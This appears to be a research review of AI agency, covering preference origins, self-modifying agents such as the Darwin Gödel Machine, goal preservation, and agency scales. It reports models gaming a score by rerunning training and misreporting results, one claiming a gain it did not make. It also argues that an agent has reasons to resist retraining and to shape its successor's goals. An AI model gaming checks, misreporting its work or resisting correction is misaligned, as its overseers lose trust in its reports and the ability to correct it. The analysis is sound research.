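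In this argument, a preference is taken to have no source in training because nobody has found one, but some possible sources are not hard to imagine. All the tedious tasks in the experiment have right answers, unlike the creative ones. A model that developers have rewarded for accuracy might convert 40 temperatures instead of 80 because each extra item is another chance to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. This would also explain why the aversion rises most clearly among reasoning models, if their training relied more on answers that a program can check. Testing repetitive tasks that cannot go wrong, such as listing any 80 numbers, would help distinguish boredom from caution. As for unwelcome truths, Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that training on human ratings, which once made models flatter users openly, may have made the flattery covert. Training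 would then be the source of the habit, even if no developer intended it.

Preferences could also come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. People often write complaints about dull work. If a model absorbed these complaints, its ranking would reflect a view that many people had stated, even though nobody used the ranking as a training target. Mazeika and colleagues suspect pretraining data because models' rankings grow more alike as the models get larger. The agreement among models from ten providers also suggests shared causes. That agreement doesn't fit well with Wang and colleagues' comparison of these preferences to the private ones of individual people.

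Wang and colleagues had no access to earlier versions of their models, so they could not trace any preference to a stage of training. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, did this for brand preferences. Asked to name a running shoe brand, most of 102 models say Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then pick, they say Brooks. The favourite changed in this way in 26 of 42 product categories. Parikh then examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training.

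The recommended brands were already linked to advice after pretraining. Teaching the models to answer questions from examples mostly left their choice of brand unchanged. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better, raised the probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training pairs contained almost no brands. A search for relevant requests among 260,000 pairs for one family of models found the recommended brand in only three of the better answers and one of the worse. Sauce choices followed the same pattern, with one model choosing pesto 5 per cent of the time after pretraining and 67 per cent after preference training.

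Training can therefore give a model a preference about things that training never rewarded, which is the core of the emergence argument. Parikh also found a possible source for such preferences. GPT-4o had judged the answers used to train one of the models, and that model's choices moved 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. The model may have picked up its preference for Brooks from GPT-4o, even though nobody specified it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces the problem further back, to the networks that score answers during training. A scoring network built on Gemma ranked "sonder" and "Wonder" among its top words, while one built on Llama favoured "imagination" from early in training to the end.

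The evidence on brands is limited because the models only recommended products and didn't have to buy or use them. The three open models also came from the same laboratory. In the smallest of these, the brands it wrote changed at a later stage than its probabilities did.

The same method would work for tedium and leisure, provided that early models are not tested with multiple-choice questions, which a model fresh from pretraining has not learned to answer. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), such models picked the first option for at least 94.9 per cent of questions, so their answers did not reflect their values. Parikh avoided this problem by having early models complete a sentence of advice and by averaging over both orders of a list.

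Finding the training stage at which a preference appears would narrow down the possible causes, but only retraining could confirm the cause. Researchers could repeat that stage with a judge that has different tastes, or with rewards that don't depend on accuracy, and see whether the aversion to tedium remains. More thorough testing of the finished model can't replace retraining. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a risk attitude they had chosen in advance, and its choices closely matched the target, but someone who saw only those choices could not have told that the researchers had chosen the preference.

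## What self-modification changes, and whether it adds agency

A self-modifying system changes itself, whereas researchers who train a model to take a particular attitude to risk change its preferences from outside. Whether self-modification makes a system more of an agent depends on which parts it changes and on who decides whether a change is an improvement.

### What a system can change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide self-improvement into changes to a model's weights and changes to its scaffold, which includes parts such as saved notes and program code. Changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, but less stable. In principle, a system could also change the objective it uses to judge its changes.

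| Part | Do current systems change it? | Who sets the standard of success? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | Yes, in ordinary use | The user, by assigning the task |
| Prompts and tools | Yes, mostly in research systems | Researchers, by choosing the tests |
| Scaffold code | Yes, in research systems | Researchers, by choosing the tests |
| Weights | Yes, in experiments, through a training procedure that people supply | Researchers, by choosing what the training rewards |
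| Objective | Only in part, when a system picks which of its weaknesses to fix | People, who still set the overall aim |

A saved note counts as self-modification if it changes how the system decides, for example when the language model that runs the boiler writes "check the forecast before heating" and the scaffold loads that line every morning. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games of the same board game. A model could improve this way by keeping good notes, so better results after practice don't show which part of a system has changed.

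The question of who judges the changes is old. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could write, alter and test its own rules of thumb for solving problems. Ren and colleagues repeat the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code without a human approving each change, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward expected over the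 rest of the machine's lifetime, taking into account the resources that computation uses.

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of leaving the code as it is

A Gödel machine rewrites its own code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite has higher utility than leaving the code alone. The rewrite may replace everything, including the proof searcher. The utility of leaving the code alone covers whatever the unmodified program would go on to achieve, including any better rewrites it would find later. Suppose a Gödel machine runs the boiler, and one rewrite would save €40 over the winter but delete the proof searcher. If the unmodified program would find a rewrite worth €60 next week, leaving the code alone has the higher utility, so the machine keeps searching. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine accepts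 is therefore the best available, given its utility function, axioms and resources.

The requirement of proof is also the Gödel machine's main limitation. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. A machine with limited time and memory must ignore many more. The machine can rewrite all of its code, but it has to justify the first rewrite by a standard of success, its utility function, that somebody else wrote.

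### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Nobody can prove in practice that a change to a language-model agent will help. A tool for running tests sounds useful, for example, but it may confuse an agent in a set-up for which nobody designed it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with testing. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains a single simple agent with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

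1. **Choose a parent from the archive.** Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Let the parent edit its own code.** The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes one new feature and builds it, which produces a child agent.
3. **Test the child.** It attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. A child that solves over 40 per cent of these and ranks in the archive's top two attempts a further 140.
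4. **Decide whether to keep the child.** It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. The agents had made changes a human engineer might make, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts at a task and having a model pick the best.

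Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons to find out what produced the gains. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents had become better at improving agents. When the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive, one bad edit made later progress harder. The archive was useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents.

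The rise to 50.0 per cent may be partly luck, because the system chose its best agent using the same tasks that produced the score. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. The evolved scaffold also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with it and 19.0 per cent with the original scaffold.

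It is less clear what modified itself. A parent stays in the archive unchanged after producing a child, so the process is closer to reproduction than to self-modification. The archive as a whole does change, but the agents cannot edit the fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping children.

### Later machines and signs of saturation

An agent with a mediocre score can still have excellent descendants. The Huxley Gödel Machine takes advantage of this by choosing parents according to the results of their whole family, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. For each candidate, it draws a random number from a distribution with the average

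(1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures)

where the counts include attempts by the agent and all its descendants. It then picks the agent with the highest draw. Suppose one agent solved 6 of its 10 tasks but its descendants solved only 24 of 50, which makes 30 of 60 for the family and an average of 0.50. Another solved just 4 of 10, but its descendants solved 38 of 50, for an average of 0.69. The machine will usually pick the second agent.

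The Mendel Gödel Machine improves edits by comparing several attempts. Earlier machines based each edit on one failed attempt at one task, which could have gone wrong for many reasons. The Mendel machine can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks. If the agent fails one task that requires searching and editing files, and another that requires editing files and reading documentation, the editing tool is the most likely cause. The machine can also compare attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages, so that one learns from another's success. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, changes to the scaffold alone raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent.

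Gains can be much smaller on tasks that played no part in the search. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, set aside 145 Polyglot tasks and ran the Huxley method twelve times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average score on those tasks rose from 57.4 to 64.0 per cent. Choosing the best of 96 early edits, each at most two steps from the starting scaffold, reached 60.6 per cent, so nearly half of the gain did not require a long chain of edits. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the Mendel machine, which used a different model and scaffold.

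A better scaffold also cannot make up for everything the model lacks. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had one frozen model play text-based games, rewrite its scaffold, and rewrite its strategy for rewriting the scaffold. An outermost layer stayed fixed, and the model had no control over the scoring. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in one moderately difficult game and by 15 to 33 points in three others. In NetHack, which was too hard for the model, rewriting the scaffold produced no improvement.

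*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves a more general kind of saturation. If a measure of quality runs from 0 to 1 and a system starts at 0.6, all its future improvements together cannot add more than 0.4, so they must eventually become very small or stop. This limits progress on a single measure, and the system could still improve at harder tasks. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that rewriting even the part that makes improvements does not enlarge the set of problems a system could in principle solve with its resources. Lu acknowledges that this does not limit practical improvement, since a system may be very far from solving everything it could in principle.

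### Changing the weights and the standard

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) extends self-modification to the weights with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, sometimes including training settings. A program updates the weights using this material, then tests the model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that leads to better answers. SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent, and the model's own material worked better than material written by GPT-4.1.

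The model has limited control over this process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-modification could in principle be any program, but that SEAL lets the model choose only the data and settings that a fixed procedure uses to update the weights. The model doesn't choose the test either, so if the researchers rewarded wrong answers, the same procedure would train it to write misleading material.

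Changes to the weights and the scaffold can also build on each other. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) proposes a cycle of building many scaffolds for a model, training the model on the resulting successes and failures, and then rebuilding the scaffolds to suit the new version. So far, Fan and Huang have completed only part of the cycle. The best of 65 scaffolds solved 52 of 100 programming tasks, only two more than the existing scaffold used for comparison, although the 65 together solved 79 different tasks. They turned some of their results into 438 training records but did not train a new model. They mention that another system, HarnessX v3, does train a model and adapt its scaffold in one loop. In HELIX, the tasks, objectives and checks all come from outside the system.

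ELITE, the coding agent in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), sets a little more of its own standard for improvement. It examines its own code and a record of earlier changes, then proposes several improvements. For each one, it identifies a weakness, a way to fix it, and the conditions for completing the work. ELITE therefore decides what is wrong with itself and when it has fixed it, but it does not choose the goal of becoming a better coding agent.

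### Does training a successor count?

AI companies now use their models to help build new ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly loose prompt. Post-training turns a text-predicting network into a useful assistant. In June 2026, Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, had not yet happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

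Inventing a new training method is harder than applying a known one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and instructions to develop a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

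GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after an adjustment for its much slower training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed in its write-up that it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training scored higher but did not match it.

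This is only one research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But the result fits what AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues, that success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers is a poor guide to success in open-ended research. The repeated runs also show a risk of having a system work towards a supplied score, because the models improved the score without improving the method it was supposed to measure.

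Even a model that could invent better training methods would not necessarily be modifying itself. Training Luna did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's weights. If a model trains a replacement that takes over its name, memory and work, there is a better case for calling the pair one system that has changed. It is also unclear whether a model and its training process should count as one system. If the boundary is broad enough to include both OpenAI and its models, that system already modifies itself, but by the same standard so does any company that retrains its staff.

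For safety, what the successor will do matters more than whether it is the same individual as the original model. A model with stable goals would have a reason to influence its successor's goals either way, because the successor's actions will affect whether the original model's goals are met.

### Why an agent would tend to keep its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most agents would try to protect their utility functions from change. An agent has to judge a possible new goal by the goals it has now, and a future in which it pursues something else will usually look worse by those goals.

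Take the heating controller whose utility function subtracts the cost in euros and 0.5 for every degree-hour below 20 °C. Suppose it could lower the 0.5 to 0.1. It would then heat less, which would save €30 over the winter but leave the house 200 degree-hours colder. The value of the change depends on which figure the controller uses to judge it:

By the present figure: 30 − 0.5 × 200 = −70

By the new figure: 30 − 0.1 × 200 = +10

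A controller that uses its present figure will reject the change, even though it would be content with the result afterwards.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) shows formally that an agent needs two properties to keep its goals. It must judge the future by its present utility function, and it must foresee that changing itself will change how it acts. An agent without the first property judges each future by whatever utility function it would have by then, so its best move is to adopt one that gives the highest value to everything. An agent with only the first property expects to go on behaving as before, so it sees no harm in modifying itself and may do so by accident. The paper also proves that an ideal agent with both properties will keep acting in ways that its original utility function rates as best, even if it can change itself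 in any way. The Gödel machine has both properties, since it must prove that a rewrite increases its present utility, and its axioms describe how its code works.

Omohundro recognised exceptions. An agent may have preferences about its own goals, like a person who wants to care less about money. It may also gain from changing its goals where others can see, for example by acquiring a taste for revenge so that its threats become credible. In rare cases, storing a complicated utility function might take more resources than it is worth. In each case the agent still judges the change by its present goals and finds that it serves them.

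An agent can also accept a change that it would have rejected had it foreseen the effects. The argument assumes that the agent can predict what a modification will do, which is why Schmidhuber required a proof. A system that relies on tests will detect only what the tests measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that edits selected for benchmark scores could introduce unintended behaviour, and that the problem could grow over successive generations. Goals could drift this way without any agent deciding to change them. The argument also implies that a model has a reason to resist retraining by its developers, but not that it is able to.

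The more basic problem with applying Omohundro's argument to current language models is that it requires a stable goal to protect. Gemma's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks reversed when the prompt gave it an evil persona, and other models' choices shifted with the wording. If a model would judge the same modification in opposite ways under its helpful and evil personas, judging by its present goals gives no single answer. The argument is therefore a better guide to how a more coherent system would behave than to how today's models do.

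### Self-modification without preferences

A thermostat that replaces its temperature setting every Sunday with a random number between 15 and 25 °C modifies itself, because it makes a lasting change to the part that determines how it acts. But it does not compare the possible settings or favour any of them, so on the three-part definition it is no more an agent than an ordinary thermostat.

With an added rule, the device restores the old setting whenever the new one leads to more complaints from the owner. Its settings will drift towards what she finds comfortable, and would drift elsewhere if she felt the cold differently. Viewed over a few months, the device passes the test of Kenton and colleagues, because its policy depends on what its actions bring about. It also has a preference for fewer complaints, in the weak sense, although an engineer supplied it. The device makes the same kind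 of change as before, but now keeps or rejects each change according to its results.

Self-modification without preferences is therefore not agency. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the weak reading of "forms preferences", because its agents look for changes that will raise their scores and its archive favours those that do. It doesn't meet the strong reading, because the researchers chose the benchmark. Barandiaran and colleagues would not count it as an agent for a similar reason, since a falling score harms the system only if the researchers' rules make it do so.

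An experimenter could test how much a system's edits depend on their results by replacing its test scores and logs with random ones. If its real performance stopped improving, the results had been guiding the edits. If it kept improving, the guidance must have come from elsewhere, most likely from what the model already knew about good software. ELITE's proposals depend on such knowledge, so it evaluates each change before making it instead of afterwards.

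Self-modification can make an existing agent more capable and make its changes last longer. It can also give an agent more control over what it will do later, including whether it keeps its present goals, but that control is useful only to an agent that has preferences.

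## Do the four levels form a single scale?

A thermostat that picks a random setting every Sunday counts as self-modifying, the last of the four levels, although it has no preferences and so doesn't meet the third. This is a problem for the view that a system must meet all the lower levels to reach a higher one.

### The case for a ladder

The order still has some logic. A preference affects what a system does only if the system can pick actions that satisfy it, so forming preferences seems to build on pursuing goals. A system that changes itself for a reason has to tell better changes from worse ones, so deliberate self-modification seems to build on preferences. A single number is also easy to use. A law could keep systems above a certain level out of power stations, and a tester could report that this year's model had moved up a level.

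Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a ladder on which each rung really does contain the ones below. A Class I system turns its input directly into output. A Class II system has a memory but follows a fixed rule. A Class III system revises the rule as a result of its own activity:

output now = T(input now) + noise

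next T = G(present T, output now)

T is the rule that turns input into output, and G determines how T changes. In a Class II system, T never changes, so only T applies. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but that not all of them are. The random thermostat does not reach Class III, because its changes do not depend on its own output.

The paper's example of a Class III system is a simulated electrical component that adjusts its sensitivity to its recent activity, and it also has no preferences. The classes nest because they are defined only by how a system processes information, not by whether it has preferences.

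### Two published ladders

*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) distinguishes reactive, goal-directed and self-directed AI. Its reactive example is Deep Q-Networks, which learn to play video games by estimating the reward each move will bring. Its goal-directed example is AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go. Its self-directed example is AutoGPT, a scaffold that breaks a person's instruction into subgoals and works through them.

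The same paper proposes a five-level version for assessing risk and writing regulations. It runs from rule-based systems at Level 0 through reward-optimised, adaptive and self-directed systems to multi-agent systems at Level 4. Tallam gives no procedure for scoring a system, and the two lists don't quite match. Deep Q-Networks learn from rewards, so they would move up from the reactive level to Level 1, alongside AlphaZero. The example at Level 4 is CICERO, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, which ranks above AutoGPT because it deals with other players. But other players are part of a system's surroundings, and their presence doesn't make the system more independent.

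*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) gives a procedure for scoring systems on six levels: dormant (0), responsive (1), conditioned (2), contextual (3), self-directed (4) and sovereign (5). A sovereign system revises its own goals and operating parameters. A rater scores the system on seven dimensions, including memory over time, social behaviour and goal formation. The score for each dimension is the highest level whose pass-or-fail test the system passes. The rater scores each dimension twice, once for periods when someone is using the system and once for idle periods, then averages the seven scores for each kind of period.

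| System | Average in use | Average when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi (companion) | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes (task agent) | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus (task agent) | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code (task agent) | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri (assistant) | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT (assistant) | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The two columns already disagree about the order. Claude Code and Siri both score higher than ChatGPT in use and lower when idle.

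A system must pass what Presgraves calls the Idle-Gap Test to score 4 or more when idle. The test removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything. Only Airi passed. It wakes on a timer, but Presgraves argues that the timer only gives it time to compute, while its internal state determines what it does. A rater who rejected this argument would cap the affected scores at 2. If all six of Airi's idle scores of 4 were capped, its average would fall to 2.14, not far above Hermes. The exception for timers is also broad enough that a program that woke every hour and computed a new random number from its last one would seem to qualify, since nobody could predict the number from the timer.

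Presgraves developed Airi and did the scoring alone, relying on about eleven months of use for Airi and mostly on public documentation for the others. The figures are therefore weak evidence about how these six products compare. Presgraves also warns that averaging assumes the levels are evenly spaced and the dimensions equally important, and considers the separate scores more meaningful than the averages.

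### The case for separate dimensions

Some of the proposed levels are abilities that a system can have at any level, just as an agent in any of the textbook classes can learn. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that reactive and proactive behaviour are "not mutually exclusive". A chess program that plans ten moves ahead must still respond to its opponent.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), places systems in a space with five dimensions:

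- goal-directedness, which at its lowest means reliably seeking some states and avoiding others
- autonomy, or starting to act without being prompted and learning from experience
- efficacy, or affecting the world without a person in between
- planning
- intentionality, or acting for reasons that the system can reflect on

Dung's dimensions are still partly ordered, because a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to score anything on the other four. A robot that moves entirely at random acts by itself and affects its surroundings, but it isn't an agent. Above that threshold, the other dimensions are independent of one another. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, score high on everything except efficacy.

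Dung also says when one system has more agency than another overall. It must score at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This rule needs no exchange rate between dimensions, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use a different set of dimensions and grade four systems on them from 0 to 5:

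| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's rule, Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The rule does not rank the other three of the six pairs. For example, Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but can only drive.

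*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that increase agency, "particularly in combination": working without instructions on how to reach the goal, affecting the world directly, pursuing a measurable objective, and planning over a long period. Someone using a search engine for a literature review has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. Chan and colleagues deny that factory robots have agency, however long they run unattended, because the robots affect only the product they are making. If the characteristics reinforce one another, averaging them will miss the effect, because a system that is moderate on all four gets the same score as one that is extreme on two and lacks the others.

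In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency separately from intelligence, along three dimensions: preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (proceeding without asking for clarification) and goal persistence (trying other ways when one fails). They suggest training probes to measure each dimension from a language model's internal activity, then shifting that activity up or down with "agency sliders". An agent in critical infrastructure might have high persistence but little rigidity or independence, while a research assistant might have more independence. They report no experiments, so the paper doesn't establish whether a model has three such internal directions or whether moving one slider would disturb the others.

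Even a single dimension may lack a common unit. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys existing tests under five headings, one of which is interaction with the environment. Two of the tests under that heading are scored differently. A navigation test divides the shortest route by the distance travelled, so a robot that travels 20 metres to a goal it could have reached in 10 scores 0.5. A tool-use test gives 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool. To combine the two scores, someone would have to decide how much skill with tools makes up for a longer route.

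### Two systems that cross

The three levels above reactive each add an ability: choosing actions by their outcomes, forming preferences that were not specified for the system, and modifying itself. A system can have or lack each ability, which makes eight combinations. If the levels form a single scale, only four of these are possible (none, the first, the first two, or all three). A system with any other combination is a counterexample.

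Suppose an evolutionary program runs the boiler by fixed rules. Every night it makes random changes to its code, tries each version on a simulated house, and keeps the one that scores best by the manufacturer's formula. It changes itself and selects by results, but people set its standard, as they do for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Now suppose a language model with fixed weights answers questions in a chat window and saves nothing between conversations. It chooses writing crossword clues over converting temperatures, however the options are worded or ordered, and nobody specified that ranking.

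None of the publications scored these two systems. Applying their definitions gives roughly the following results:

| Scheme | Evolutionary program | Frozen model | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four levels, counting the highest reached | Self-modifying | Preference-forming | Program |
| Four levels, counting only an unbroken climb | Goal-directed | Preference-forming | Model |
| Kagan and colleagues | Class III | Class II, if the weights are the rule | Program |
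| Tallam, five levels | Adaptive | No level fits | Unclear |
| Presgraves, in use | Near 0, as nobody converses with it | Higher on social and creative behaviour | Model |
| Presgraves, idle | 2 or more on some dimensions | 0 | Program |
| Dung | More autonomy and efficacy | More intentionality, if it can reflect on reasons | Neither |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | More autonomy and efficacy | More complex goals, more generality | Neither |
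| Chan and colleagues | More direct impact, clearer objective | No clear lead | Program |
| Boddy and Joseph | More independence and persistence | More rigid preferences | Neither |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Autonomous Agency Scale gives a 5 for cognitive autonomy to a system that modifies its own cognitive architecture, which the evolutionary program arguably does, but it caps scheduled idle activity at 2. A rater could therefore give the same nightly run a 5 or a 2, depending on whether they treat the clock as a schedule or as a source of computing time. Chan and colleagues might also compare the program to a factory robot and conclude that it has no agency. But no plausible adjustment would make all the rows agree, because the schemes give high scores for different things.

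A defender of the ladder could reserve the top level for systems that change their own evaluation criteria. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a system's working rules, the mechanisms that modify them and the criteria for evaluating the modifications. The evolutionary program changes only its working rules, so it would drop to the goal-directed level. If the top level also required changes to the criteria to be based on the system's own preferences, every system there would have to form preferences, and the counterexample would disappear. But the ladder would then no longer show whether a system rewrites its own code, which can make the system much harder to predict even when someone else sets its criteria.

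### Capacity and permission

Autonomy levels often describe what a system's owner lets it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It illustrates them with one agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is given the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page when asked.
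2. **Collaborator.** They divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the work but asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. **Approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The user can watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

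The agent is no more capable at level 5 than at level 1, because its developer has changed only when it must stop and ask. Even a program that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision. Feng and colleagues describe such a program as having low agency and high autonomy.

Confusing the two can make a system look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether agents can earn money by themselves. An observer-level agent succeeds and an approver-level agent fails, but the second would have succeeded if a user had clicked "approve" once, so the two agents pose similar risks. The idle scores on the Autonomous Agency Scale have the same problem, because a company could increase a chatbot's score by giving it a loop to run in, which would change neither its weights nor whether it has stable preferences.

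The test Feng and colleagues propose doesn't fully separate permission from capacity. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needs to reach that rate. A weak agent that never asks for help would receive a low level because it fails alone, even if its developer designed it to run unsupervised.

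### When one scale is still useful

A single scale works well when people agree on the task and on what the number measures. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving the car does and when a person must be ready to take over. All the vehicles do the same job, so the levels can be compared. A single scale is also harmless when one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension, because any sensible way of combining the scores will then put the two in the same order.

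The certificates that Feng and colleagues suggest would meet the first condition. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. Inspectors could then examine the planning of agents at the top two levels more closely, and check whether agents at levels 2 and 3 ask for help when they should.

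Combining a threshold with a profile suits more general purposes. Bent first requires a system to meet minimum conditions for being an agent, then grades it on five dimensions. In one example, a system interacts with its environment at an advanced level but barely qualifies on learning. A regulator could use the threshold to decide which systems a law covers and the profile to decide what it requires of each.

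Boddy and Joseph go further and propose that regulators limit agency and that insurers base premiums on it. A limit on an average score would be easy to get around. If the limit were 3 out of 5, a developer could raise an agent's independence from 3 to 5 and stay within the limit by cutting its persistence from 3 to 1. A separate limit on each characteristic would prevent that, but regulators who accept that the characteristics are more dangerous together would also need to limit how many can be high at once.

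## Where current AI systems fall

The table gives a separate verdict on each ability for six kinds of current AI system, because the four levels don't form a single scale. A system with "no" in the goal-directed column is reactive. The preference-forming column uses the strong reading, so a ranking counts only if nobody specified it. The frontier models are the leading ones of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

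| System | Goal-directed | Preference-forming | Self-modifying | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spam filter | No | No | No | Its rule takes no account of results | High |
| Base language model completing text | No, though it can imitate writers who have goals | No sign of it | No | How pretraining works | Moderate |
| Chat model answering one question | Weakly | Possibly | No | Repeated choices between tasks | Moderate on goals, low on preferences |
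| Frontier model working as an agent | Yes | Possibly | Only until the run ends | Altered tasks, long projects, replays of incidents | High on goals, low on preferences |
| The same agent with lasting memory | Yes | Possibly | Yes, through its notes | Edited summaries, improvement with practice | Moderate |
| Scaffold that rewrites itself | Yes, towards a supplied score | No sign of it | Yes | Research systems tested on new tasks | High, except on preferences |

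The system's boundary differs from row to row. The frontier agent is one run of a model with its scaffold, and the row below also includes the files that persist between runs.

### Filters, text completers and chat models

Suppose a spam filter moves a message to the junk folder when it estimates at least an 80 per cent chance of spam. Blocking a message is worthwhile only if

probability of spam > cost of losing a wanted message ÷ (cost of losing a wanted message + cost of seeing spam)

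so 80 per cent is the right threshold if losing a wanted message is four times as bad as seeing an unwanted one. Then the email company starts deleting junk immediately, which makes a lost message 99 times as bad. A goal-directed filter would now wait until it was 99 per cent sure, but the fixed one keeps blocking at 80. Anyone can read the rule, so there is little doubt about this verdict. A filter that retrains itself on its owner's corrections would be a different case.

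A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. During pretraining, its predictions affect its score but not the text that comes next, which people have already written, so training can't favour outputs for their effects on the world. Given the first page of an explorer's diary, a base model may write a sensible plan for reaching the pole, but the plan belongs to the explorer in the text. Confidence that the model itself isn't goal-directed is only moderate, because the same model might continue a software agent's log with sensible commands, and a scaffold could carry them out. The evidence is mostly against base models having preferences, since they nearly always picked the first option when given multiple-choice questions about values.

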